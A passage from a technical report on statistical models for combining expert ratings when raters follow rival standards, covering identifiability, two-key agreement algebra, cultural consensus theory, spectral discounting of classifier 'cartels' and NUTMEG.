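A theorem by Kruskal extends this to unbalanced keys, full confusion matrices and more than two labels. For each rater, write a matrix with a row for every latent class, containing the probabilities of that rater's possible reports. The Kruskal rank of the matrix is the largest number $R$ such that every set of $R$ rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose there are $m$ classes, all of which occur, and three raters whose mistakes are conditionally independent. If

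$$R_1+R_2+R_3\;\ge\;2m+2$$

then the ratings determine the prevalences and all three matrices, up to label swapping. With yes/no papers $m$ is 2 and the right-hand side is 6. A rater who says yes more readily to good papers than to bad ones has two different rows, hence a rank of 2. Three such raters reach 6 exactly. A coin-flipper's two rows are identical, so the rank is 1, the sum drops to 5 and the guarantee lapses.

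Counting parameters leads to the same conclusion. Three yes/no raters produce eight patterns of votes, whose probabilities add up to 1, so seven of those probabilities are free. The model also has seven parameters: one prevalence and two success rates per rater. But counting can mislead. Allman and colleagues cite an example by Goodman with three classes and four yes/no variables. It has 14 parameters and 15 free probabilities, so the count suggests that the model is identifiable. However, the distributions it can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings fit the same data.

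Ibrahim and colleagues instead use only the joint answers of pairs of raters, so the raters need not all have rated the same items. They assume that, for each label, some rater on the panel hardly ever gives that label to an item that doesn't deserve it. One well-trained rater who shares some items with every other rater would be enough to recover the others' confusion matrices. But "well-trained" here means accurate against the single key, and on a divided panel each of two rival schools could put forward such a rater.

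### Adding a second key

A yes counts as +1 and a no as −1, and a paper's labels in the keys of schools A and B are $a$ and $b$. Each key contains as many yeses as noes. Rater $i$ from school A votes $a$ when right and $-a$ when wrong, so the vote is $a\,m_i$, where $m_i$ is +1 with probability $p_i$ and −1 otherwise. The average of $m_i$ is the rater's competence, $c_i = 2p_i-1$.

Now multiply two votes together and average over papers. For two A raters the product is $a^2m_im_j$, and since $a^2$ is always 1, only the competences remain. For an A rater and a B rater the product is $ab\,m_im_j$, and the average of $ab$ is the key correlation $r$. So, provided that the raters' mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the keys,

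$$g_{ij}=\begin{cases}c_i\,c_j & \text{within a school}\\ r\,c_i\,c_j & \text{across schools}\end{cases}$$

If every rater has a competence of 0.7 and the key correlation is 0.2, agreement is 0.49 within a school and 0.098 across schools. This means that members of the same school agree on 74.5% of papers and members of different schools agree on 54.9%.

Suppose school A has at least three raters, so that their agreement with one another determines their competences. The laboratory must then learn about school B from how B's raters agree with A's and with one another. With $n$ dissenters in school B, there are $n+1$ unknowns (a competence for each dissenter, plus $r$) and $n(n+1)/2$ useful equations. One dissenter gives one equation in two unknowns, two give three equations in three unknowns, and three give six equations in four unknowns.

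### A lone dissenter

A lone B rater agrees with A rater $i$ to the extent $r\,c\,c_i$. The laboratory knows $c_i$ and can divide by it, but what is left is the product $rc$, and nothing in the table separates the factors. Suppose the product is 0.14. These experts would all produce it:

| Key correlation $r$ | Papers on which the keys agree | Competence $c$ | Papers on which the expert matches their own key |
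|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.14 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.28 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.70 | 85% |
| 0.14 | 57% | 1 | 100% |

The expert in the top row belongs to the majority school and is barely better than chance, while the expert in the bottom row never makes a mistake. Both rows nevertheless produce the same full distribution of ratings, not just the same pairwise agreements. Given A's label for a paper, the dissenter's vote matches it with probability $(1+rc)/2$, independently of the other votes. A single-key model with one poor rater fits this distribution exactly, so more papers or more A raters would not help distinguish the two cases.

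If only one of the laboratory's six experts asks whether an argument would still hold for a far more capable AI system, the table of ratings can't show whether he was careless.

The ambiguity is limited because neither $r$ nor $c$ can exceed 1, so each must be at least as large as their product. A lone rater who scores 0.9 against the majority's key therefore has a competence of at least 0.9 and a key that correlates with the majority's at 0.9 or more. Low scores are less informative about the rater than high scores, which is a problem because laboratories mostly use low scores to decide whom to ignore.

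### Two dissenters

A second B rater adds the missing equation. Write $s_1=rc_1$ and $s_2=rc_2$ for the two products that the laboratory can get from the A raters, and $g_{12}=c_1c_2$ for the dissenters' agreement with each other. Then

$$r^2=\frac{s_1s_2}{g_{12}},\qquad c_1=\frac{s_1}{r},\qquad c_2=\frac{s_2}{r}$$

In the example, $0.14\times0.14/0.49=0.04$, so $r$ is 0.2 and both dissenters have a competence of 0.7. (The negative root just turns B's key upside down.)

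This works only if the laboratory knows that the two belong together and if $r$ is not zero. When the keys are unrelated, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are both zero, and the laboratory has only the product $c_1c_2$, as it would with any two raters and no third.

A more serious weakness is that three equations for three unknowns leave no data to test the model. Suppose the two dissenters share no standard but compared notes before they voted. They would agree with each other more than their agreement with the majority suggests, and the formulas would turn this extra agreement into a key correlation and two respectable competences. A second key can't explain dissenters who agree with each other less than a single-key model predicts, because $r^2$ would have to exceed 1.

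### Three or more dissenters

With three B raters, their competences can be calculated from their agreement with one another, by the same division that works for any three raters with a common key, and it no longer matters whether $r$ is zero. Each B rater's agreement with school A then gives a separate estimate of $r$, and the model requires the three estimates to be equal. If they were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the laboratory would know that its model was wrong, most likely because the third rater does not belong in school B.

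A single-key model has no way to reproduce such a group. It gives each B rater the competence $rc$ and so predicts an agreement of $r^2c_ic_j$ between two of them, when the real figure is $c_ic_j$. The difference is their excess agreement:

$$(1-r^2)\,c_i\,c_j$$

When competence is 0.7 and the keys correlate at 0.2, the single-key model predicts a correlation of 0.02 between two B raters, but the actual correlation is 0.49. This means they agree on 74.5% of papers, when the model predicts 51%. Independent carelessness does not produce this excess, because it lowers a rater's agreement with everyone. The excess correlation shrinks as the keys converge, to 0.31 when the keys agree on 80% of papers and 0.09 when they agree on 95%.

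The laboratory can also infer each rater's school from the ratings. If two raters belong to the same school, the ratio of their agreement with a third rater is the same whoever the third rater is, and it equals the ratio of their competences. If they belong to different schools, the ratio depends on the third rater. In the example, an A rater's agreement with a third rater is five times a B rater's if the third rater is from A (0.49 against 0.098), but only a fifth of the B rater's if the third rater is from B. A lone dissenter cannot be compared this way, because their school has no other member to serve as the third rater.

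### Three from each school

The derivation so far has assumed balanced keys and raters who are equally accurate on good and bad papers. Kruskal's condition requires neither assumption. Two keys sort papers into four latent classes: approved by both schools, only by A, only by B, or by neither. A single yes/no rater can't separate four classes, but a pair of one A rater and one B rater can. Allman and colleagues treat several variables as one composite variable in this way throughout their proofs. For a pair who both match their own keys 85% of the time, the probabilities are as follows.

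| Paper | A yes, B yes | A yes, B no | A no, B yes | A no, B no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both schools approve | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Only A approves | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Only B approves | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Neither approves | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The four rows are linearly independent, so the pair has a Kruskal rank of 4. The ranks of three such pairs sum to 12, which exceeds the $2\times4+2=10$ required for four classes. Six raters, three from each school, are therefore enough to determine how common each kind of paper is and how accurate each rater is by their own school's standard. The solution also identifies each rater's school without being told it, because A raters treat "both approve" and "only A approves" alike.

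The result requires that every rater is informative, that the two keys differ, and that the raters' mistakes are independent once both keys' labels are fixed. The laboratory must also know that there are four classes. Allman and colleagues assume throughout that the number of classes is known, and leave finding it to others.

By their general formula, a model with four classes is generically identifiable from five yes/no variables, but three A raters and two B raters are one of the exceptions. The formula presumes a rater whose habits differ across all four kinds of paper, which membership of a school rules out. When the five are grouped into pairs, one person is left over, say an A rater, who responds identically to papers that both schools approve and papers that only A approves. Two of that person's four rows are the same, so the rank is 1 and the sum is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, one short of the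 threshold in Kruskal's condition. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, so 9 does not prove that five raters are too few. In the balanced case, five are just enough if the laboratory knows which school each rater belongs to, as the equations for two dissenters showed.

### A cartel or a culture

The same algebra appears in two literatures that take opposite views of the dissenters. Parisi and colleagues derive it for their cartel of classifiers. If $\beta$ stands for the share of items whose true answer is yes minus the share whose true answer is no, the covariance between two different classifiers is

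$$(1-\beta^2)\times\begin{cases}c_i\,c_j & \text{both honest, or both in the cartel}\\ r\,c_i\,c_j & \text{one of each}\end{cases}$$

where a cartel member's competence is its accuracy at hitting the cartel's target, and $r$ links the target to the truth. (The entry for two cartel members takes the target to have the same balance of yeses and noes as the truth.)

When all classifiers are honest, each off-diagonal entry in the table of covariances is the product of two classifiers' competences, up to a common factor. A table of such products has rank one. Parisi and colleagues prove that a cartel raises the rank to two, meaning that it takes the sum of two such tables to reproduce the covariances, and they conjecture that $k$ independent cartels raise it to $k+1$.

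Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, start from anthropology. Cultural consensus theory dates from the mid-1980s. It deals with people who answer questions about a shared body of knowledge or belief, and estimates the answers that the group holds to be true along with how well each member knows them. The version by Anders and colleagues covers answers on a continuous scale and allows several cultures, each with its own truths. Their central theorem concerns the correlation between any two people's answers:

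$$\rho(X_i,X_j)=\rho(X_i,T_i)\;\rho(X_j,T_j)\;\rho(T_i,T_j)$$

Here $X_i$ stands for person $i$'s answers and $T_i$ for the truths of that person's culture. The first two factors measure how closely each person follows their own culture, and the last is the correlation between the two cultures' truths. When both people belong to the same culture, the last factor is 1. The product has the same form as $r\,c_i\,c_j$, but applies to ratings on a scale.

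Each answer is the culture's truth plus an independent error, so the covariance between two people's answers equals the covariance between their cultures' truths. Dividing this by the product of the standard deviations of the two people's answers gives the three factors.

This version of the model also accounts for strictness by letting each person shift all their answers up or down and stretch or compress them around the middle of the scale. Neither change affects the correlations between raters, so a strict rater and a lenient one who share an answer key still produce a correlation table of rank one. Simple differences in strictness like these therefore can't produce a second factor, although differences in cut-offs on a coarse scale still could.

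| | Parisi and colleagues | Anders and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Yes or no | Continuous scale |
| Second group | "Malicious cartel" with its own target | Culture with its own truths |
| Competence of its members | Accuracy at hitting the target | Correlation with the culture's truths |
| Goal | Recover the one truth despite the group | Recover each group's truths |
| Treatment of the second group | Little or no weight | Its own set of answers |

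Anders and colleagues attribute the difference to purpose. Forecasting models estimate the ground truth, so they pool raters across cultures, whereas cultural consensus theory estimates what each culture holds true. A question such as whether a disease will spread next year will turn out to have one right answer, so a single estimate makes sense. It is less clear that the importance of a research result has one right answer. Either way, "cartel" and "culture" are judgments about the raters that modelers make before they look at any ratings.

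### How well discounting protects the result

Parisi and colleagues also tested the discount. Their method finds the single multiplication table that best fits the covariances and uses its entries (the leading eigenvector) as voting weights. A cartel whose target is unrelated to the truth gets no weight, as long as

$$\sum_{\text{honest}}c_i^2\;>\;\sum_{\text{cartel}}c_i^2$$

When the keys overlap, the discount is only partial. On the earlier panel of seven A raters and three B raters, a B rater would get a third of an A rater's weight.

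The condition compares sums of squared competence, so a majority of raters is neither necessary nor sufficient. Five raters who match their key 85% of the time ($5\times0.49=2.45$) outweigh seven who match theirs 75% of the time ($7\times0.25=1.75$), and the method would then ignore the seven.

That helps to explain the earlier simulation with 100 classifiers. The honest ones had accuracies spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8, and the cartel members matched their own target with an accuracy of 0.7. With a cartel of 20, the spectral method produced a nearly perfect predictor, while majority voting and EM started from the majority vote did much worse. With a cartel of 33, the spectral method still clearly beat majority voting. It also gave the most accurate classifier the largest weight in at least 80% of runs, and one of the five largest in more than 99%. Running EM from the spectral method's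 labels did not improve the results significantly.

The simulation's settings imply that a cartel would need about 37 members to defeat the method, because its total squared competence would then exceed that of the honest classifiers. An honest classifier has an average squared competence of about 0.093, and a cartel member has 0.16. A cartel of 20 therefore totals 3.2 against the honest classifiers' 7.5, while a cartel of 33 comes close, with 5.3 against 6.2. So discounting works well against a group with the smaller total, whether or not that group is right.

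Ratings can also show evidence of a second group when none was deliberately included. Parisi and colleagues trained 33 standard machine-learning algorithms on 17 real datasets, without giving any algorithm a different target. On the datasets where the typical algorithm barely beat chance, the covariances were far from rank one and resembled those of a panel with a cartel. The leading factor accounted for 51.4% of the variation on average, and the next for 15.0%. Conversely, Anders and colleagues warn that a real second culture may leave no visible second factor if it is small or if its truths correlate highly with those of the largest culture.

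### Exchanging the schools

Even when a panel's ratings determine both keys, they don't determine which key is true. Swapping the names of schools A and B leaves the agreements at $c_ic_j$ within schools and $r\,c_i\,c_j$ across them. Each key can also be reversed independently, so the two-key solution has eight versions that fit equally well (two directions for each key, times two ways of naming the schools).

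We can rule out the upside-down versions just by assuming that experts do better than chance by their own school's standard. This is a weaker assumption than the one in single-key models, that everyone does better than chance by one common standard. Two versions remain, and they differ only in which key is called the truth.

On the panel of seven and three, both keys meet the usual requirement that raters be right more than half the time on average, since average accuracy is 77% if A's key is the truth and 65% if B's key is. Choosing A's key therefore requires a further assumption, that the truth is whatever the larger or more coherent group follows. This assumption enters EM through the majority vote used as its starting point, and the spectral method through the use of the leading eigenvector.

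If experts reach their standards independently and each is somewhat more likely to reach a good one than a bad one, the larger school probably has the better key. But members of a school usually don't reach their standards independently, and seven people who learned a standard from one teacher provide closer to one piece of evidence than seven. The laboratory could also change which key the model treats as true just by inviting enough extra B raters.

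A model that keeps both answer keys doesn't require an assumption about which one is correct. But if the laboratory wants one label per paper, it has to choose between the keys wherever they disagree.

### Shared error and shared standard

The equations for school B hold for any $b$ that several raters follow and that differs from A's key on some papers, whether $b$ is a standard or a common mistake.

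Suppose three of the raters accept school A's standard but rely on the same automated summary instead of reading the papers. The summary misdescribes the results, leading its readers to the wrong verdict on 40% of good papers and 40% of bad ones. Each of the three departs from the summary's verdict on 15% of papers, at random. Their agreement with one another is 0.49, and their agreement with the A raters who did read the papers is 0.098. Three competent members of a rival school whose key agrees with A's on 60% of papers would produce the same figures. The two cases also match on every pattern of votes, because the summary's verdicts replace $b$ in each formula.

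The laboratory should give the three careless readers the papers and ask them to vote again, but it should think hard before overruling the three competent dissenters. The laboratory can infer from excess agreement that a group's members share some influence, and with three or more members it can measure how strongly that influence affects each member's votes. It can't learn from the ratings whether the influence is a sound basis for voting.

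In the survey of health beliefs that Anders and colleagues report, 66 people rated how important 30 habits are for good health, and the model sorted them into groups of 39, 14 and 13. The two smaller groups considered avoiding genetically modified food and periodically detoxifying the body much more important than the majority did. The model estimated that the group of 13 was, on average, slightly more precise about its own consensus answers than the other groups were about theirs. A member of that group can thus rank as highly competent under cultural consensus theory. The model was not designed to determine whether periodic detoxification improves health, which is a medical question.

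A shared error is hardest to detect when every rater makes it. If all ten raters on a panel used the faulty summary, there would be no second factor, no excess agreement and no dissenters. A single-key model would fit perfectly and estimate every rater's accuracy at 85%, even though they rated only 57% of the papers correctly.

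## Models that allow more than one answer key

On the panel of ten, school A voted four to three against one paper, and all three B raters voted for it. A single-key model rejected the paper and rated the B raters as barely better than chance. After estimating how accurate the raters are and how far the keys overlap, a two-key model labels the paper "no" in A's key, with a probability of 79%, and "yes" in B's key, with a probability of 99%.

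A model with more than one answer key has to match each rater to a school of thought. Cultural consensus theory infers the schools from the ratings. A method from crowdsourcing uses no answer keys and instead scores raters by how many others answered as they did. In NUTMEG, a more recent model, the user must specify each rater's group.

### Marking a test without the answers

Cultural consensus theory began with a single key. In 1986, Romney, Weller and Batchelder, in *Culture as Consensus*, built a model for anthropologists, whose informants often give conflicting answers about their own culture. In the model, each informant $i$ has a competence $D_i$, the probability of knowing the answer to a question. An informant who doesn't know picks one of the $L$ options at random. Two informants both know the answer with probability $D_iD_j$. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and a guess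 matches the other person's answer with probability $1/L$. The share of questions on which they match is therefore

$$m_{ij}=D_iD_j+\frac{1-D_iD_j}{L},\qquad\text{so}\qquad D_iD_j=\frac{L\,m_{ij}-1}{L-1}$$

With two options, the right-hand side is agreement minus disagreement, and $D_i$ is the competence $c_i$ used so far. Each pair of informants gives one such product. A factor analysis finds the competences that best reproduce all the products together, and Bayes' rule then combines the answers.

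Romney and colleagues tested this on questions whose answers they knew. They gave 41 students 40 true/false questions of general knowledge. The competences they inferred from agreement between the students' answers correlated at 0.93 with those they got by marking the tests, and the inferred key was right on 39 questions. A key inferred from only four of the students, two strong and two weak, was right on 37. The full group's key missed one question because most students believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. The inferred competences were also slightly too high on average (0.54 against 0.49), as shared mistakes would make them.

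In Guatemala, a single answer key fitted townspeople's judgments about contagion well, but not their judgments about medicine. They sorted 27 diseases twice, once by whether each is contagious and once by whether it needs "hot" or "cold" medicine. On contagion, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%, and the average competence was 0.82. On hot and cold medicine, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores on the first.

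Two rival keys could produce a pattern like that, so Romney and colleagues refitted the model to the 12 people with positive scores. If those 12 had shared one key, a single factor should have dominated. The refit again gave two factors of nearly equal size (24% and 22%), and Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants held no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold medicine. A laboratory could make the same check when a single key fits its panel badly. The poor fit doesn't establish that there are two schools, because the dissenters may not agree with one another either.

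### Several cultures, each with its own key

Where the single key failed, the 1986 model simply did not apply. Anders and Batchelder published a version with several cultures for true/false answers in 2012, and Anders and colleagues followed in 2014 with one for continuous scales. The user supplies the table of ratings and the number of cultures. The model then describes the rating that person $i$ gives to item $k$ as

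$$x_{ik}=a_i\,\bigl(T_{s(i)k}+\varepsilon_{ik}\bigr)+b_i$$

Here $s(i)$ is the person's culture, which this report calls a school, and $T_{s(i)k}$ is the item's value in that school's key. The mistake $\varepsilon_{ik}$ averages zero and has a standard deviation of $E_i\lambda_{s(i)k}$, the person's typical error multiplied by the item's difficulty, so a high $E_i$ means low competence. The stretch $a_i$ and the shift $b_i$ account for strictness.

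Each item has a separate difficulty for each school. A paper on which two schools disagree can therefore be easy for both, with a different answer in each, instead of just looking hard to judge. It can also be easy for one school and hard for the other. For example, school A may only have to check whether a result replicated, while school B has to imagine how a much more capable system would behave.

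Different values of these quantities can produce the same ratings. For example, doubling every $E_i$ and halving every $\lambda$ has no effect on them, so Anders and colleagues fix the typical difficulty at a neutral value. They also center each school's shifts on zero and its stretches on one, so the model measures a rater's strictness only relative to their own school. If everyone in school B is stricter than everyone in school A, the difference appears in B's key. In Anders and colleagues' survey of health beliefs, the largest culture rated the habits as less important overall than the other two did. The model treated this as part of what that culture believes, but its members may instead have used the scale cautiously.

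Like EM, the fitting procedure estimates each quantity from the others, but it draws values at random instead of settling on the best ones. It starts with a guess for every quantity, then repeatedly redraws each one from its probability distribution given the current values of the rest: a school's key from its members' ratings, a person's typical error from the distance between their ratings and that key, and a person's school from how well each key accounts for their ratings. After many rounds, the share of rounds a person spends in a school estimates the probability that they belong to it. Anders and colleagues typically ran three separate sequences of 12,000 rounds and discarded the first 4,000 of each, after which the initial guesses should no longer matter.

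In a simulation with 30 items and three cultures of 20 people each, the model put all 60 people in the right culture. Its estimates correlated with the true values at 0.94 to 0.99 for the keys and response biases, 0.92 for people's typical errors and 0.84 for item difficulty. When the model was allowed a fourth culture, it assigned no one to it. In other simulations, it recovered cultures of only six members from 30 items, and cultures of 25 members from as few as nine items.

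That is a good result, but the problem was fairly easy because the simulation drew the three keys independently, making them nearly unrelated, and its settings imply that a typical person's judgments correlated at about 0.85 to 0.9 with their own culture's key. Rival schools of alignment research probably agree on a good deal. A laboratory with six experts would also have at most three in each of two equal schools, half the size of the smallest cultures that Anders and colleagues report recovering. Three per school are enough in principle, but only with far more papers than anyone is likely to rate.

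The survey of health beliefs was a harder test, because its three keys correlated at 0.56 to 0.68. There were no correct answers to compare the groups with, but a few facts that the model never used lend them some support. The group of 14, whose key put the most weight on healthy habits in general, also reported the most concern about healthy living when asked afterwards. Fewer than half of the group of 13 lived in the United States, compared with more than half of each of the other groups. The two small groups both opposed genetically modified food but disagreed about animal products, so the model had not simply split one group of enthusiasts in two. The method doesn't always find divisions, since one culture was enough to describe how 18 students estimated the probability of 30 future events.

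One weakness is that every expert has to belong to exactly one school. An expert might make no mistakes but judge half of the papers by A's standard and the other half by B's. If the two keys correlate at 0.2, this expert's ratings correlate at 0.6 with either one ($0.5\times1+0.5\times0.2$). The model would assign the expert to one school and count departures from that school's key as error. This case is plausible in alignment research, where someone could reasonably hold experiments to one standard and conceptual arguments to another.

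Even with more than one answer key, the ratings alone cannot show whether a lone dissenter is careless or has a different viewpoint. The model can treat him as a careless member of school A, or as a school of one whose key is his own ratings. The model will still give a probability for each possibility, but these probabilities depend on the priors, the assumptions the user made beforehand about how common small schools and large errors are. They are easy to mistake for findings about the dissenter.

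### Letting the number of schools vary

Anders and colleagues' model needs the number of cultures in advance. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, estimate it along with the model's other parameters. They use a stick-breaking Dirichlet process prior, in which the first culture takes a random share of the people, the second takes a random share of those who remain, and so on. In theory the number of cultures has no fixed limit, though in practice they set a cap. Later cultures tend to be small, and most stay empty.

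They also change what a key is. In the earlier models a key is a list with one entry per item, so 30 entries reveal nothing about a 31st. Gürkan and Suchow use a pretrained neural network to turn each item into a list of numerical features $\phi_k$, and they give each culture its own weights $\omega_s$ on those features:

$$T_{sk}=\phi_k\cdot\omega_s$$

This kind of key extends to items nobody has rated. A laboratory could use it to estimate what each school would think of a new paper, as long as the features capture what the schools care about.

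They fitted the model to 40 sets of ratings, including first impressions of faces, the funniness of jokes, the riskiness of activities and the healthiness of foods. A single culture was never the best fit, and the average number of cultures was just under five. In 23 of the sets, one culture included at least half of the people. On items not used to fit the model, allowing several keys raised the average share of variation explained from 33% to 41%.

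| What people rated | Cultures found | Variation explained, one key | Variation explained, several keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of daily activities | 2 | 26% | 32% |
| Healthiness of foods (lay people) | 2 | 52% | 56% |
| Healthiness of foods (experts) | 2 | 43% | 43% |
| Effectiveness of leaders | 7 | 31% | 35% |
| Trustworthiness of faces | 8 | 29% | 34% |
| Funniness of jokes | 12 | 27% | 27% |

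Some of the extra cultures may be careless raters, or raters who use the scale in an unusual way, rather than groups with rival standards. The model divided 19 food experts into two cultures and the joke raters into 12, but neither division improved its predictions for new items. A real difference in standards should improve them. The model also found more than one culture in judgments of the age and hair color of faces, where rival standards are hard to imagine, although one culture was clearly dominant there. Finding more than one culture in all 40 sets therefore doesn't show that all 40 contain rival standards, though the gains on unseen items do suggest that many of the divisions are real.

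### Scoring raters by the company they keep

Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, object that a single answer key underrates people who hold a reasonable minority view. Their method assesses reliability without estimating any answer key. It assumes that considered answers form clusters and careless answers scatter, so a reliable worker will usually be in a large group.

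Each task contains several questions, such as which of 12 pictures show a computer. This matters because on one yes/no question even random answers would form two big groups, whereas two people rarely give the same 12 answers by luck. For every pair of workers on a task, the method measures the distance between their answers and converts it into a probability that the two belong to the same group. Adding up one worker's probabilities gives the expected size of that worker's group. The result is a table of group sizes with a row for each worker and a column for each task, and the last step approximates the table with one number per worker and one per task:

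$$\text{group size}_{ik}\approx\lambda_i\,\mu_k$$

Tian and Zhu call $\lambda_i$ the worker's reliability and $\mu_k$ the task's clarity.

They collected answers from 402 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Of the nine tasks, three involved finding objects in pictures, two choosing the most beautiful pictures, and four counting things. They report that the products explain 73% of the table, but they calculated that figure from a ratio they did not square. The usual sum-of-squares measure would give about 93%. Neither figure is much evidence about the workers, because the clearest task had a clarity of 69 and the most confusing one about 10, and differences that large between tasks would produce a good fit even if all the workers were equally reliable.

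A test across tasks gives better evidence. Tian and Zhu calculated each worker's reliability from the five picture tasks alone, and in most comparisons the top-ranked workers gave more consistent counts than the bottom-ranked ones. When they calculated reliability from all the tasks, the ten top-ranked workers together produced counts of 65, 5, 8 and 26. The true numbers were 65, 5, 8 and 27, and the averages over all 402 workers were 53.7, 5.0, 9.9 and 22.9.

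The method fails on the picture with 65 figures. The task was to count humans, and the figures were small human-shaped drawings. Most workers counted them, but some answered 0, presumably because a drawing of a human is not a human. That reading of the question is defensible and probably not careless. But the method always ranks the workers who answered 65 above those who answered 0, because more workers gave that answer. Tian and Zhu mention this consistency as an advantage, since the result doesn't depend on where the calculation starts.

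The same thing would happen on the panel of ten. Suppose that all ten experts make no errors by their own school's standard, and that the two schools give the same answers on six tasks out of ten. On those six tasks, all ten raters form one group. On the other four, the seven A raters form one group and the three B raters form another. The method then gives a B rater 88% of an A rater's reliability, roughly the score of an A rater who gives a stray answer on one task in seven. If the schools disagreed on every task, the figure would be three sevenths, or 43%. The method lowers B raters' scores less than a single-key model would, but for the same reason, which is that there are only three of them.

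A 2010 model by Welinder and colleagues can treat either group of workers as the reliable one, depending on where the fitting starts. As Tian and Zhu describe it, each task has a position on one or more hidden dimensions, and each worker has a personal set of weights on them. Workers can therefore have slightly different standards without being sorted into schools. Tian and Zhu adapted the model to the counting tasks. From most random starting points, the one-dimensional version gave 65, 5, 8 and 26, the same as their own method. From a bad starting point it gave 0, 5, 8 and about 24, because the fit treated the workers who answered 0 as reliable. Over 50 starts, its average answers for the first and last pictures were 63.7 and 25.96, which match what exactly one such bad start in 50 would produce.

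This is a problem for anyone who needs a count, and Tian and Zhu are right to complain about it. But if a panel has two schools, a laboratory that ran the model from many starting points and kept all the solutions would at least learn that there is a choice to make. It would not learn this from a method that always chooses the larger group's answers.

### Telling the model who belongs together

NUTMEG avoids the problem of finding schools by taking each rater's group as an input. Ivey and colleagues built it by extending MACE, the model in which a rater either copies the true label or "spams". For every item, NUTMEG draws a separate true label $T_{ig}$ for each group $g$, with all labels equally likely. A rater who isn't spamming copies their own group's label, so the chance that rater $j$ reports label $l$ becomes

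$$\theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[T_{ig}=l]+(1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jl}$$

where $\theta_j$ and $\xi_j$ are the rater's trustworthiness and spamming distribution, as in MACE. Having a label for each group solves the main problem, since B raters no longer lose competence for departing from A's key. But MACE's trouble with strictness on scales of three or more levels remains.

The model draws the groups' labels independently of one another, so agreement between groups plays no part in estimating competence. This makes competence harder to estimate in small groups. If a group has only one member, who says yes as often as no, and the spamming distribution is also even, the chance of any rating is $\theta/2+(1-\theta)/2=1/2$, whatever $\theta$ is. The ratings then carry no information about this person's competence, not even the lower limit that agreement with another group would otherwise provide. A group needs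 at least three members before its ratings determine each member's competence.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, split 80/20 into a majority and a minority. Five annotators labeled each of 500 items, choosing between two possible labels. The share of items on which the groups disagreed varied from none to all, and the average rate of spamming from 0 to 25%. As disagreement rose, Dawid-Skene, MACE and the other single-key methods kept recovering the majority's labels but missed more of the minority's. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels.

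It did less well for the minority, mainly because it had too little data from them. If each item gets five annotators from a pool that is 20% minority, about a third of items will have no minority label ($0.8^5\approx0.33$). NUTMEG fills those gaps using the minority's labels for other items to which the majority gave the same label.

NUTMEG's estimates of competence correlated with the annotators' true competence at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. This is a large improvement, but the simulation closely followed NUTMEG's own assumptions, including perfect knowledge of each annotator's group. Ivey and colleagues add that the correlations did not differ significantly between majority and minority annotators. This doesn't establish that MACE treats the minority fairly, because halving every minority annotator's score would leave the correlation within the minority unchanged. Comparing the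 two groups' average scores would reveal any unfairness.

NUTMEG also underestimates disagreement between groups that almost always disagree and overestimates it between groups that almost never do. Two schools of alignment research that agreed on nearly every paper would therefore look more divided than they are.

A second simulation measured how many labels a minority needs when the groups disagree on 20% of items and the spamming rate is 10%. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to get 92% of its labels right. When it made up 10%, even 15 were not enough. Both designs give an average of 1.5 minority labels per item, so what matters is roughly how many members of the small group see each item. Ivey and colleagues advise making sure that each group covers the items instead of buying more labels overall. The laboratory would therefore deliberately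 send every paper to some B raters, which costs much less than enlarging the panel until enough of them turn up by chance.

They then tried NUTMEG on real ratings of the politeness and offensiveness of short texts, grouping the annotators by gender, age, race and education in turn. They trained a language classifier with a separate output for each group, and checked how closely its predictions matched the spread of labels from new annotators in the same group. On politeness, the classifier did better when trained on NUTMEG's labels than on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw ratings, but there was no significant difference on offensiveness.

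Ivey and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign that offensiveness ratings did not vary systematically between the groups. The annotators still disagreed, however. In the texts, Ivey and colleagues found encouraging remarks with vulgar words, which some people might call offensive, and unkind remarks that others might excuse as sarcasm. The annotators seem to have had different standards for swearing and sarcasm that did not follow gender, age, race or education. If so, they may have belonged to schools other than the ones given to the model.

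### When the groups are wrong

If a rater is listed in the wrong group, NUTMEG can again underestimate her competence because of her viewpoint. Suppose the laboratory lists one of the three B raters under school A, perhaps because she works with people from that school. NUTMEG then scores her against A's key, and her estimated competence falls from 0.70 to 0.14. The competences of the other two B raters can no longer be estimated separately, because ratings from a group of two determine only the product of its members' competences. Splitting one school into two by mistake does less harm, because no rater is scored against the wrong key. However, each half has fewer ratings, and NUTMEG's tendency to overestimate rare disagreements would make the halves look more different than they are.

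Alignment researchers have no reliable label for their school of thought. Their employers, supervisors and past publications are only clues, as the demographic details were in the offensiveness data. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping annotators by their behavior instead, but they did not test this.

Sorting raters into groups doesn't separate competence from viewpoint if the groups still share an answer key. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2014 model by Venanzi and colleagues that sorts crowdworkers into communities while it estimates each worker's reliability and the true labels. Members of a community depart from the true labels in similar ways, which helps when each worker has labelled only a few items. But the model has only one true label per item, so an accurate B rater and a careless A rater can look alike when measured against A's key, and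 could easily end up in the same community.

Belay and colleagues propose a simpler procedure for the case where nothing is known about the annotators except their ratings. For each pair of annotators, it calculates Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, on the items that both labelled. It treats one minus kappa as the distance between the two annotators and groups annotators with a standard clustering algorithm. Each cluster gets its own labels by majority vote among its members, and a language model learns from the clusters' labels.

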